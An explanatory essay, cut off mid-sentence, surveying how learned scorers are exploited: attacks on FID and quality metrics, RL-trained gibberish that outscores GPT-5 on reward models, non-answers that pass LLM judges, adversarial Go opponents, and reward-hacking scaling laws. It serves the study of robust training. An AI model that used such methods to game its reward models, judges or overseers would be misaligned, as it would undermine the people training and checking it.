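Lower is better, and a set has a distance of 0 from itself.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked FID in both directions. For each photograph, they started from random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to bring the noise's embedding close to the photograph's. The resulting noise images had an FID of 1.05 from ImageNet. They then made invisible changes to the photographs themselves, of at most 0.01 per pixel value (about 2.5/255), to push the embeddings away from the originals. This raised the FID to 7,929.

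The Inception Score held up better in one of their tests, where noise images at ImageNet's resolution scored a high 137 but real ImageNet photographs scored 251. A longer search might have found noise that scored higher. At CIFAR-10's resolution, noise scored 95 and real images 11.5. The two papers evidently computed the score differently, since Barratt and Sharma had measured about 64 for ImageNet.

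The attack on FID shows that a label-trained encoder can give static and a photograph nearly the same embedding. Any score computed from the embedding alone, such as a class probability or a similarity to a caption, then has almost no information to distinguish them. Inception had no self-supervised training, so the failure does not require contrastive learning or a second encoder for text. It does not require an output layer either, because FID, like CLIP, compares embeddings.

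### Networks that grade image quality

Image-quality metrics are closer to the scorers that companies rely on, because they learn from people's ratings of pictures. A no-reference metric grades an image or video without access to an undistorted original. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 such metrics against attacks that raise the score without improving the picture. Learned metrics had become more accurate than traditional ones but also more vulnerable. Some of the 15 resisted the attacks well, so scorers with the same general purpose can differ greatly in robustness. The study adapted its attacks from other vision tasks, and an attack designed against a particular metric might still defeat the ones that did best.

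The attacks have developed quickly. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 attack that finds a single noise pattern that raises the score of any image it is added to. Its successor computes a separate pattern for each image, which works more often and is less visible. Another method confines the changes to textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

Quality grading has since moved to multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) benchmarks these judges with ten attacks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The quality tests use 750 DALL-E 3 images and the texts they should match. Some judges derive a score from the probability of an answer such as "yes", and others break the text into many small questions about the image.

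The older metrics typically started from networks trained on ImageNet's labels, so they support the same conclusion as AlexNet, but for human ratings instead of class names. The multimodal judges cannot support it because they are built on models that learned to predict text, and one of the two models in the quality tests, LLaVA-1.5, processes images with a CLIP encoder. A successful attack on such a judge may only be exploiting CLIP again.

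### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Reward models for chatbots usually fail on readable text, for instance by overrating long or flattering answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked whether they also give high scores to obviously meaningless text. Language models trained against a scorer tend to keep producing natural language, so the team placed a scrambling step between the language model and the scorer.

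The attacking model writes an answer as a list of token numbers, each standing for a word fragment. A fixed table then maps each number to a token in the reward model's vocabulary. In one version, the table keeps the numbers the same, but the two models have different vocabularies, so the same number stands for a different fragment. In the other, the models share a vocabulary and the table shuffles the numbers at random. In both versions, a sensible answer becomes gibberish before the reward model scores it.

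Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacking model. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and the answer with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}.$$

Training made answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. It included no penalty for drifting from the initial model, and the attack used only the reward model's scores. After training on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, the team tested the attack on 100 other prompts, again with eight answers each. The reward models were two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

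| Text | Llama version, mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen version, mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

On the Llama version, the shuffled gibberish scores 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. On the Bradley–Terry scale that reward models use, that difference implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a judge would prefer the gibberish.

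The high scores came from the search. Strangeness alone does not explain them, since random tokens did far worse than real answers. Scrambling does not explain them either, since before any training the shuffled answers scored −18.2 on the Llama version, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5's. CLIP showed the same pattern with the ten painting titles, where only optimised noise beat the paintings.

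Zhang and colleagues also shortened the gibberish from the mismatched vocabularies to see how much of it the Llama version needed. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 scored above 30. A length limit would have stopped these texts. It might not stop an attacker who trained under that limit, because the attacking model here was not rewarded for making shorter texts score well.

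A quirk in the set-up may also have helped this version of the attack. Some of the attacking model's token numbers were too large for the Llama vocabulary, and the program replaced them with the last valid number. This probably explains the reserved marker that fills much of the published example. The marker hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and a reward model could well behave erratically on a token it has almost never processed. However, the shuffled version left such markers in place and scored even higher with repeated fragments of program code and words from several languages.

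Both reward models began as language models that learned to predict text, so neither is free of self-supervised pre-training. The error could come from that stage, from the preferences or from the combination, and the experiment cannot separate these. It shows that later training on preferences does not always remove the weakness, and that the weakness can occur without a modality gap, noisy image captions or a cosine read-out. Because of the scrambling step, the result shows which errors exist but not how often a chatbot would find them in ordinary training.

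### One set of attacks on three kinds of text scorer

Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on a contrastive dense retriever, a reranker and a preference-trained reward model. Three of the attacks repeatedly edit a text that deserves a low score, for at most 512 steps. Each step tests up to 256 variants and keeps the best 16. One attack adds typing errors and misplaced words, another swaps tokens using gradients, and the third makes swaps proposed by a language model that fills in blanks. The other attacks insert a whole sentence or the search query.

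The table gives success rates before any defensive training. The numbers in brackets are the average steps needed, with failures counted as 512.

| Attack | Dense retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and misplaced words | 99.7% (63) | 94.2% (122) | 93.3% (98) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 100% (16) | 97.9% (62) | 95.3% (94) |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 100% (34) | 93.8% (88) | 99.3% (49) |
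| Unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Query inserted into an irrelevant passage | 4.3% | 3.1% | – |

All three scorers failed almost every time against an attacker who could keep editing. Two of the editing attacks use no gradients, so hiding the weights would not have prevented these failures. However, every editing attack took the fewest steps against the contrastive retriever, and gradient-guided swaps defeated it about six times as fast as they defeated the reward model. This is some evidence that contrastive scorers have an extra weakness.

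It is weak evidence, though, because the scorers differ in much besides their training signal. The retriever is a version of BERT-base with about 110 million parameters, while the reranker has 600 million and the reward model 3 billion. The retriever and reranker were trained with the same loss, so the loss cannot explain why the retriever fell faster. Size, read-out and earlier training are all still possible explanations.

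The criteria for success also differed. An edited passage had to rank first, among 8.8 million passages for the retriever and 100 for the reranker. For the reward model, an answer that people had rejected only had to outscore, once edited, the one they had chosen. The team had removed prompts on which any of the reward models already got this comparison wrong, so the attack never started with an advantage. An inserted sentence succeeded if it raised a good text's score at all. The row for inserted sentences has the largest gap in the table, between 31.2% and 2.3%, but an unrelated sentence may be a more obvious fault in a chatbot's answer than in a web passage.

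All three models started from networks that had undergone self-supervised pre-training on unlabelled text, and the retriever had also undergone contrastive pre-training. The comparison therefore shows that a scorer need not be contrastive to fail almost completely, but it does not show whether self-supervised pre-training contributed to all three failures.

Language models prompted to act as judges are vulnerable too. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found sets of short non-answers that these judges accept as correct. In 22 of 24 pairings of judge and test set, at least one non-answer from the set passed on more than 90% of questions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews many related attacks.

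### Go programs that learned from their own games

KataGo learned Go from its own games, without captions, human ratings or earlier training on text or any other data. Its main training target was the winner under the rules of the game, which is close to what the evaluator should measure. Someone could still call this training self-supervised, because no person supplied the targets and the program also learned to predict side facts such as the opponent's next move.

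Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that withstanding an opponent is the whole purpose of a Go program, and that KataGo checks its network's estimates by searching many moves ahead.

Wang and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo from random weights. The opponents learned only from their own moves, so that they would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. A beginner would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so training began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched more. Training the opponent that exploits rings of stones took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.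 The earlier opponent, which won by making KataGo pass too soon, took 0.13%.

More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Searching that many positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

KataGo's win estimates show the scorer's error directly. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured the ring. A high estimate early in the game may be correct, because sound play might still save the stones, but it is wrong once the capture is unavoidable.

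Different sequences of moves can trigger this error. A Go expert on the team studied the games, learned the strategy and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Without further training, the trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but still surprising for an opponent that loses to human amateurs.

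Retraining worked well against the attack that prompted it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

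*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of three defences: longer training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different architecture.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, version of December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, version of December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
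| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Last attacker of the series, trained further | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules against repetition forbid the recapture that KataGo needs. The attack does not involve rings, and training on one known weakness had not fixed this one.

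The nine rounds were more thorough. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker, and it soon won more than 95% of them when it searched 256 positions per move. The next attacker then found a ring of another size or with different stones inside it. People barely notice such differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way. The retraining made attacks harder, and the separately trained attack won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But that attack took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training against them, which limited how many variants the defence could cover.

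KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. To test this, the team trained a transformer from scratch on its own games until it played at about the level of top professionals. The original ring attack, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it, and a version trained further won 78%. Convolution is therefore not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

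The Go results show that a scorer can be exploitable without self-supervised pre-training, even if its target is exact and its average play is superhuman. The team still suspects self-play as a cause, because a program that meets only opponents with its own blind spots may never have reason to build or attack a ring. That can explain why ordinary training did not expose the weakness, but not why KataGo still misjudged the next variant after practising against so many rings. The team does not rule out a more general fault in deep learning.

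## Training a generator to maximise a score

The opponents that beat KataGo came from researchers who were looking for its weaknesses. A developer who trains a chatbot or an image generator on a learned score wants better answers or pictures, but the procedure is much the same. The generator produces outputs, the scorer rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more probable. In the simplest version, the average update moves the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

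$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator produces output $y$. With the score split into quality $q$ and error $s-q$, this equals

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[q(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(s(y)-q(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The first term raises the average quality and the second raises the average error, but the training program computes only their sum. A generator can therefore act as an attacker without any information about the scorer or any objective to deceive it. It only has to produce, by chance, an output that the scorer overrates. The update makes such outputs more common in later batches, which reinforce them further.

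Training cannot reinforce a scoring error that the generator never triggers. For example, chatbots seldom write gibberish, so researchers had to scramble a language model's output before reinforcement learning found the gibberish that reward models overrate. The errors that training finds therefore depend on both the scorer and what the generator was likely to produce at the start.

### Where true quality peaks

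*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as they are optimised against a learned reward model. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

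They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original generator $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new generator favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

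$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

Made-up constants show what the best-of-$n$ formula implies. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | True score |
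|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Choosing among ten answers already gives 72% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing among 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing among 100. The gain declines slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of answers. Under this formula, losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. In reinforcement learning, nothing similar slows the divergence, and a long training run can keep increasing it. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats and returns to zero at 148.

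Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data for up to 1,000 answers, then successfully used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at the start, and they warn that it probably fails there.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because they shrink the gain from optimisation but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

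Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Generator size mattered surprisingly little. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This test covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

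The gold model is also a learned scorer, from the same family of language models as the proxies, so any error it shares with them counts as quality in these curves. If people were the judges, true quality might therefore peak earlier than the formulas predict.

### What later work changed

Some methods train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but quality again rose and then fell. The problem persists without a separate scorer because the training still optimises a judgement inferred from a limited set of preferences.

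Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, and the preference data contain $M$ comparisons. They proved that no method with a divergence of at most $K$ can raise the expected quality by more than

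$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit arises because the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and a divergence of $K$ allows roughly as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ draws. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Once the optimiser has found the best of those that suit the prompt, the data contain no information to guide further selection.

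More data therefore help, but with steeply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to optimise, by letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The assumption of independent answers is unrealistic because a real reward model generalises from the answers it has seen to similar ones, but the experiments agree fairly well with the formula. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found the highest gold score for each proxy by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. With their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a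 straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted clearly better than the $\log M$ curve only for the larger proxies.

### One image generator and three scorers

These curves come from text, where scorers normally begin as language models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a comparison closer to the question about CLIP. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, separately against three kinds of scorer, for about 3,000 steps each. The first, HPS, is the preference-tuned version of CLIP. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. (Its name comes from an earlier detector, not from the self-supervised method DINO.) The third, ORM, is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

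Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images. That run's measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200, by which time the images' HPS and aesthetic scores had risen and their scores for containing the right objects had fallen. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced plain scenes with an object in the middle, which matched the prompts better but scored worse for aesthetics and human preference.

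All three runs also produced the same kind of fault, which Hong and colleagues call structural artefacts. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove them, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with artefacts in one image and not the other. They recorded which image each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half a correct answer.

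| Scorer | Type | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image-quality metric | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | Small network on CLIP embeddings | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | Multimodal language model | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | CLIP, fine-tuned on preferences | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | Multimodal language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
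| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | Multimodal language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, fine-tuned on preferences | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

Models with similar accuracy in this table can fail in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs, and were right in roughly three quarters of the rest. Training on their scores does little to discourage or encourage artefacts. MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score gave the faulty image the higher score more often than chance would explain, so an optimiser could raise these scores by adding faults.

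The results show no split between scorers trained in different ways. The least accurate scorer is a quality metric, not a CLIP model, and the most accurate is built on BLIP, which, like CLIP, learned contrastively from images and captions. The comparison is imperfect because Grounding DINO also learned to match parts of images to phrases, and multimodal language models often process images with a CLIP-like encoder. Still, a scorer that counts detected objects led to artefacts, as did a CLIP-based one.

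Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for this fault. ArtifactReward prompts an existing multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic search used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question. ArtifactReward was correct on 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.80, although it had the advantage of being designed for the task.

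Adding it to the training raised the images' realism scores from GPT-4o. The table gives these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Janus-Pro-1B and a version with 7 billion parameters.

| Scorer used in training | 1B | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
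| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The smaller generator became more realistic under every scorer, even with its artefacts, so these figures do not show that training made it worse. The larger generator started out better, and training it on HPS lowered both its realism and its overall score, which fell from 0.469 to 0.451. This meets even the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires the generator to end up worse than it started. GPT-4o is also a learned scorer, but the generator had not trained against it.

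Using CLIP's score as the only reward leads to a similar conflict. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator this way for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two scores for human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Those losses are modest, and a second score for how well images match their texts rose by 6.2%, so some of the gain in CLIP score was probably real.

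Generators can also exploit scorers based on explicit rules. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image satisfies the prompt's requirements about its objects. Training raised the score from 0.20 to 0.98, but the generator often left out the background or simplified the scene. The required objects were there, so the score was correct, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of the picture's quality.

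### A robot that learned from CLIP

Optimising a CLIP score sometimes produces the intended behaviour. *VLM-RM* (2023) used CLIP as the only reward for a simulated humanoid robot. The program rendered an image of the robot and computed its CLIP score for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and reinforcement learning adjusted the robot's movements to raise that score. The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, do the splits, stand up and raise its arms. It did not properly learn to stand on one leg, put its hands on its hips or cross its arms.

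Lindner and colleagues were surprised to see little evidence of reward hacking. In early experiments with smaller CLIP models, they saw some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but it disappeared with larger models. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest model available. They had no true reward to compare with and relied on people's judgement of the robot's behaviour, which they acknowledge is somewhat subjective.

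The restricted search is a likely reason for the success. An attacker who edits pixels can produce static, but this robot could only move its joints, so every image that CLIP scored showed a humanoid in some posture. There may be few such images that CLIP badly overrates. An optional step also moved each image's embedding towards the line between the embeddings of "a humanoid" and the goal sentence, which reduced the influence of differences unrelated to the task. CLIP can evidently be reliable enough on a much smaller set of images even if it is exploitable when any image is allowed.

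### Keeping the search within bounds

Developers can restrict a generator in a similar way by penalising changes to its behaviour. The usual method maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original generator $\pi_0$. The ideal solution gives each output the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}.$$

An output that was very improbable before training can still come to make up most of the generator's outputs if its score is high enough. Suppose that the original generator produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and that the exploit scores 10 points more than everything else. Training raises its share to about 2% with $\lambda=1$ and to 99.8% with $\lambda=0.5$. A penalty that looks safe can therefore fail after a fairly small adjustment, and developers can't calculate the safe value without knowing which exploits exist.

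Experiments with real generators suggest that the penalty mainly delays exploitation. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, and its effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Liang and colleagues similarly found that the penalty slowed the rise of the score in image generators, but that runs with and without it showed similar faults at similar scores.

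Stopping early works if someone can tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model, whereas a developer needs fresh human judgements or a scorer not used in training. One stopping point may also be too late for some prompts and too early for others. Ba and colleagues found that the range of scores differs considerably between prompts, and proved that pushing all prompts towards a single target score can cause hacking on some of them. Their method sets separate targets for each prompt, based on the best images the generator has produced for it.

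Combining several scorers helps to the extent that their errors differ. Over-saturated colours raise the HPS score but don't help Grounding DINO find objects, so combining the two should limit how far a generator can exploit either one. Hong and colleagues got steadier improvement from the combination, but the images were still over-saturated and had artefacts, which neither scorer reliably penalises. Liang and colleagues report that adding HPS to GenEval restored the missing backgrounds and delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it, so they still recommend stopping training early.

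A weak scorer can also spoil a combination of scorers. Ba and colleagues measured how accurately scorers predict people's choices between images, and found 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS and 88% for the best scorer. They argue that weaker scorers are easier to exploit, so they use a vision-language model to check the generator's images for early signs of collapse during training. When it detects them, the program drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

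Best-of-$n$ can only select outputs that the unchanged generator produces. Choosing among 50 images gives a divergence of 2.9 nats from the generator's distribution, however badly the scorer errs. But best-of-$n$ rarely finds images that the generator seldom makes. Noise optimisation is meant to find them. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, so a program can keep the model fixed and adjust the starting noise by gradient steps until the finished image scores highly.

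An earlier method, DNO, tries to prevent exploitation by keeping the noise statistically ordinary. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not enough, because two nearly identical noise inputs can produce very different images. In a search for dark images, DNO produced an almost black picture without the white cat from the prompt. The perturbation budget in an ordinary attack on a classifier works better as a limit because it applies directly to the pixels that people see.

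Their own method, MIRA, penalises change in the distribution of finished images. For a prompt $c$, a starting noise $z_0$ and an adjusted noise $z$, it minimises

$$-s(x,c)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x\mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x\mid z_0,c)\big),$$

where $x$ is the finished image and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for images, so the program estimates it from the sizes of the diffusion model's predictions at each denoising step. Two different images could have similar totals, which means that the estimate might miss some changes. Zhai and colleagues therefore also used a separate measure, CMMD, which compares the CLIP embeddings of two sets of images. The distance from the original model's images was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

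In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's pictures of animals to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, although MIRA's had lower aesthetic scores. With a newer image generator and another scorer, the figure was only 56%. MIRA's advantage over best-of-$n$ also depends on the goal. Against best-of-50 with the same computing time, MIRA won 53% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o when the goal was aesthetics, but at least 80% when the goal was unusually bright or dark pictures. For qualities that the generator often produces anyway, best-of-$n$ seems to be nearly as good.

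The defences in this group so far leave the scorer unchanged and limit how hard the generator can search. Others change how the scorer supplies its signal, for example by smoothing its gradients, or train the reward model to resist exploitation.

### Must a scorer withstand maximisation?

Some researchers think that a learned scorer never needs to be reliable at its maximum. A well-known dispute on this point concerns the old argument that human values are fragile, because an advanced AI that learned them with one component missing could produce a terrible world. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is clearly wrong, yet image generators that learned from photographs do not leave out noses and produce faces that people take for real.

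Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied that he would be reassured when the image a system rates most face-like looks human. Defenders of Grace's analogy objected that face generators sample from a learned distribution of faces rather than search for the top-rated image. A better generator produces more realistic samples, however much computing power it uses.

Both claims fit the evidence, because they concern different operations. By Bayes' rule, sampling a face means drawing an image $x$ with probability

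$$p(x\mid\text{face})\propto p(x)\,p(\text{face}\mid x).$$

Static almost never appears, even if a classifier is certain that it is a face, because its $p(x)$ is minute. Soares's image maximises $p(\text{face}\mid x)$ alone. Researchers who run such a search on ordinary classifiers mostly get unrecognisable patterns, as Nguyen and colleagues did with AlexNet.

The two operations are also the ends of a single scale, set by $\lambda$. If the score is $\log p(\text{face}\mid x)$ and the original generator samples from $p(x)$, the formula for penalised training gives exactly $p(x\mid\text{face})$ at $\lambda=1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the original generator could produce. The practical disagreement is about how small $\lambda$ must be for a system to be useful.

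For faces, $\lambda$ can stay large because good faces are common among photographs. Soares's defenders argue that the most valuable uses of AI, such as writing an exceptional essay or devising a plan unlike anything people have tried, require moving far from typical outputs, where the scorer is least reliable. One of them predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would make nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. The other side answers that developers can keep improving the generator and the scorer together, so that novel plans become typical outputs of a better generator. None of the experiments described here decisively tests either prediction, though the robot trained with CLIP shows that a restricted search can produce behaviour nobody demonstrated.

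*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that scorers will face strong optimisation in practice. Many proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on helper models that train or check a main system. If the helper's output is the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper, so the essay rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. It rates the risk as lower for a system that imitates examples and for a helper that only audits the finished system. Even an auditor faces some optimisation pressure if developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again.

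The essay's ratings are subjective, as are its estimates of a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the economy and a 35% chance that they never do. Its main recommendation is to use training methods that still work when the helper has exploitable errors, because a decade of work on robust models had brought only modest progress. This recommendation does not depend on the exact figures.

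Alex Turner, another safety researcher, would avoid the conflict by designing agents differently. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* criticises designs in which an agent looks for plans that a separate grader will rate highly. Suppose the agent is meant to make diamonds and the grader predicts how many a plan will yield. An agent that optimises only for the grade has an incentive to choose a plan that causes a false prediction. The better the agent searches, the more reliable the grader has to be, across a set of plans that grows exponentially with plan length.

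Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves, rather than a high score for its plans. It would still plan, but would have no reason to look for plans that corrupt its own predictions, since those plans produce no diamonds.

Critics reply that this moves the difficulty to giving the agent the right values. A capable agent whose values differ slightly from the intended ones may still find plans that satisfy its values but that people would reject. Considering only a few plans doesn't help by itself, because the process that proposes them may already have selected for the wrong thing. Turner's argument is also about what a trained agent tries to do, so it doesn't rule out exploitation during training. A generator with no goals can still learn to exploit a reward model, because training updates push it toward outputs that score highly.

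A more practical reply is that developers can correct the scorer during training. A reward model only has to score the current generator's outputs accurately. When the generator finds an exploit, people give the resulting outputs low ratings, developers train the reward model on those ratings, and the generator's training continues. On this view, a fragile scorer requires more human labels but does no lasting harm.

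Face generators offer some support for this. Many of the most convincing ones are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to raise the score given by a second network that tells real pictures from generated ones. Because the second network keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures, an exploit tends not to last. These generators also complicate the claim that face generators never maximise a score, since they were trained to score highly, although the scorer kept changing.

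Gao and colleagues worked out how much such retraining could help. If the constants in their formula stay the same and the distances $d$ of successive rounds add up, dividing a run into $k$ rounds with a new reward model each time adds

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

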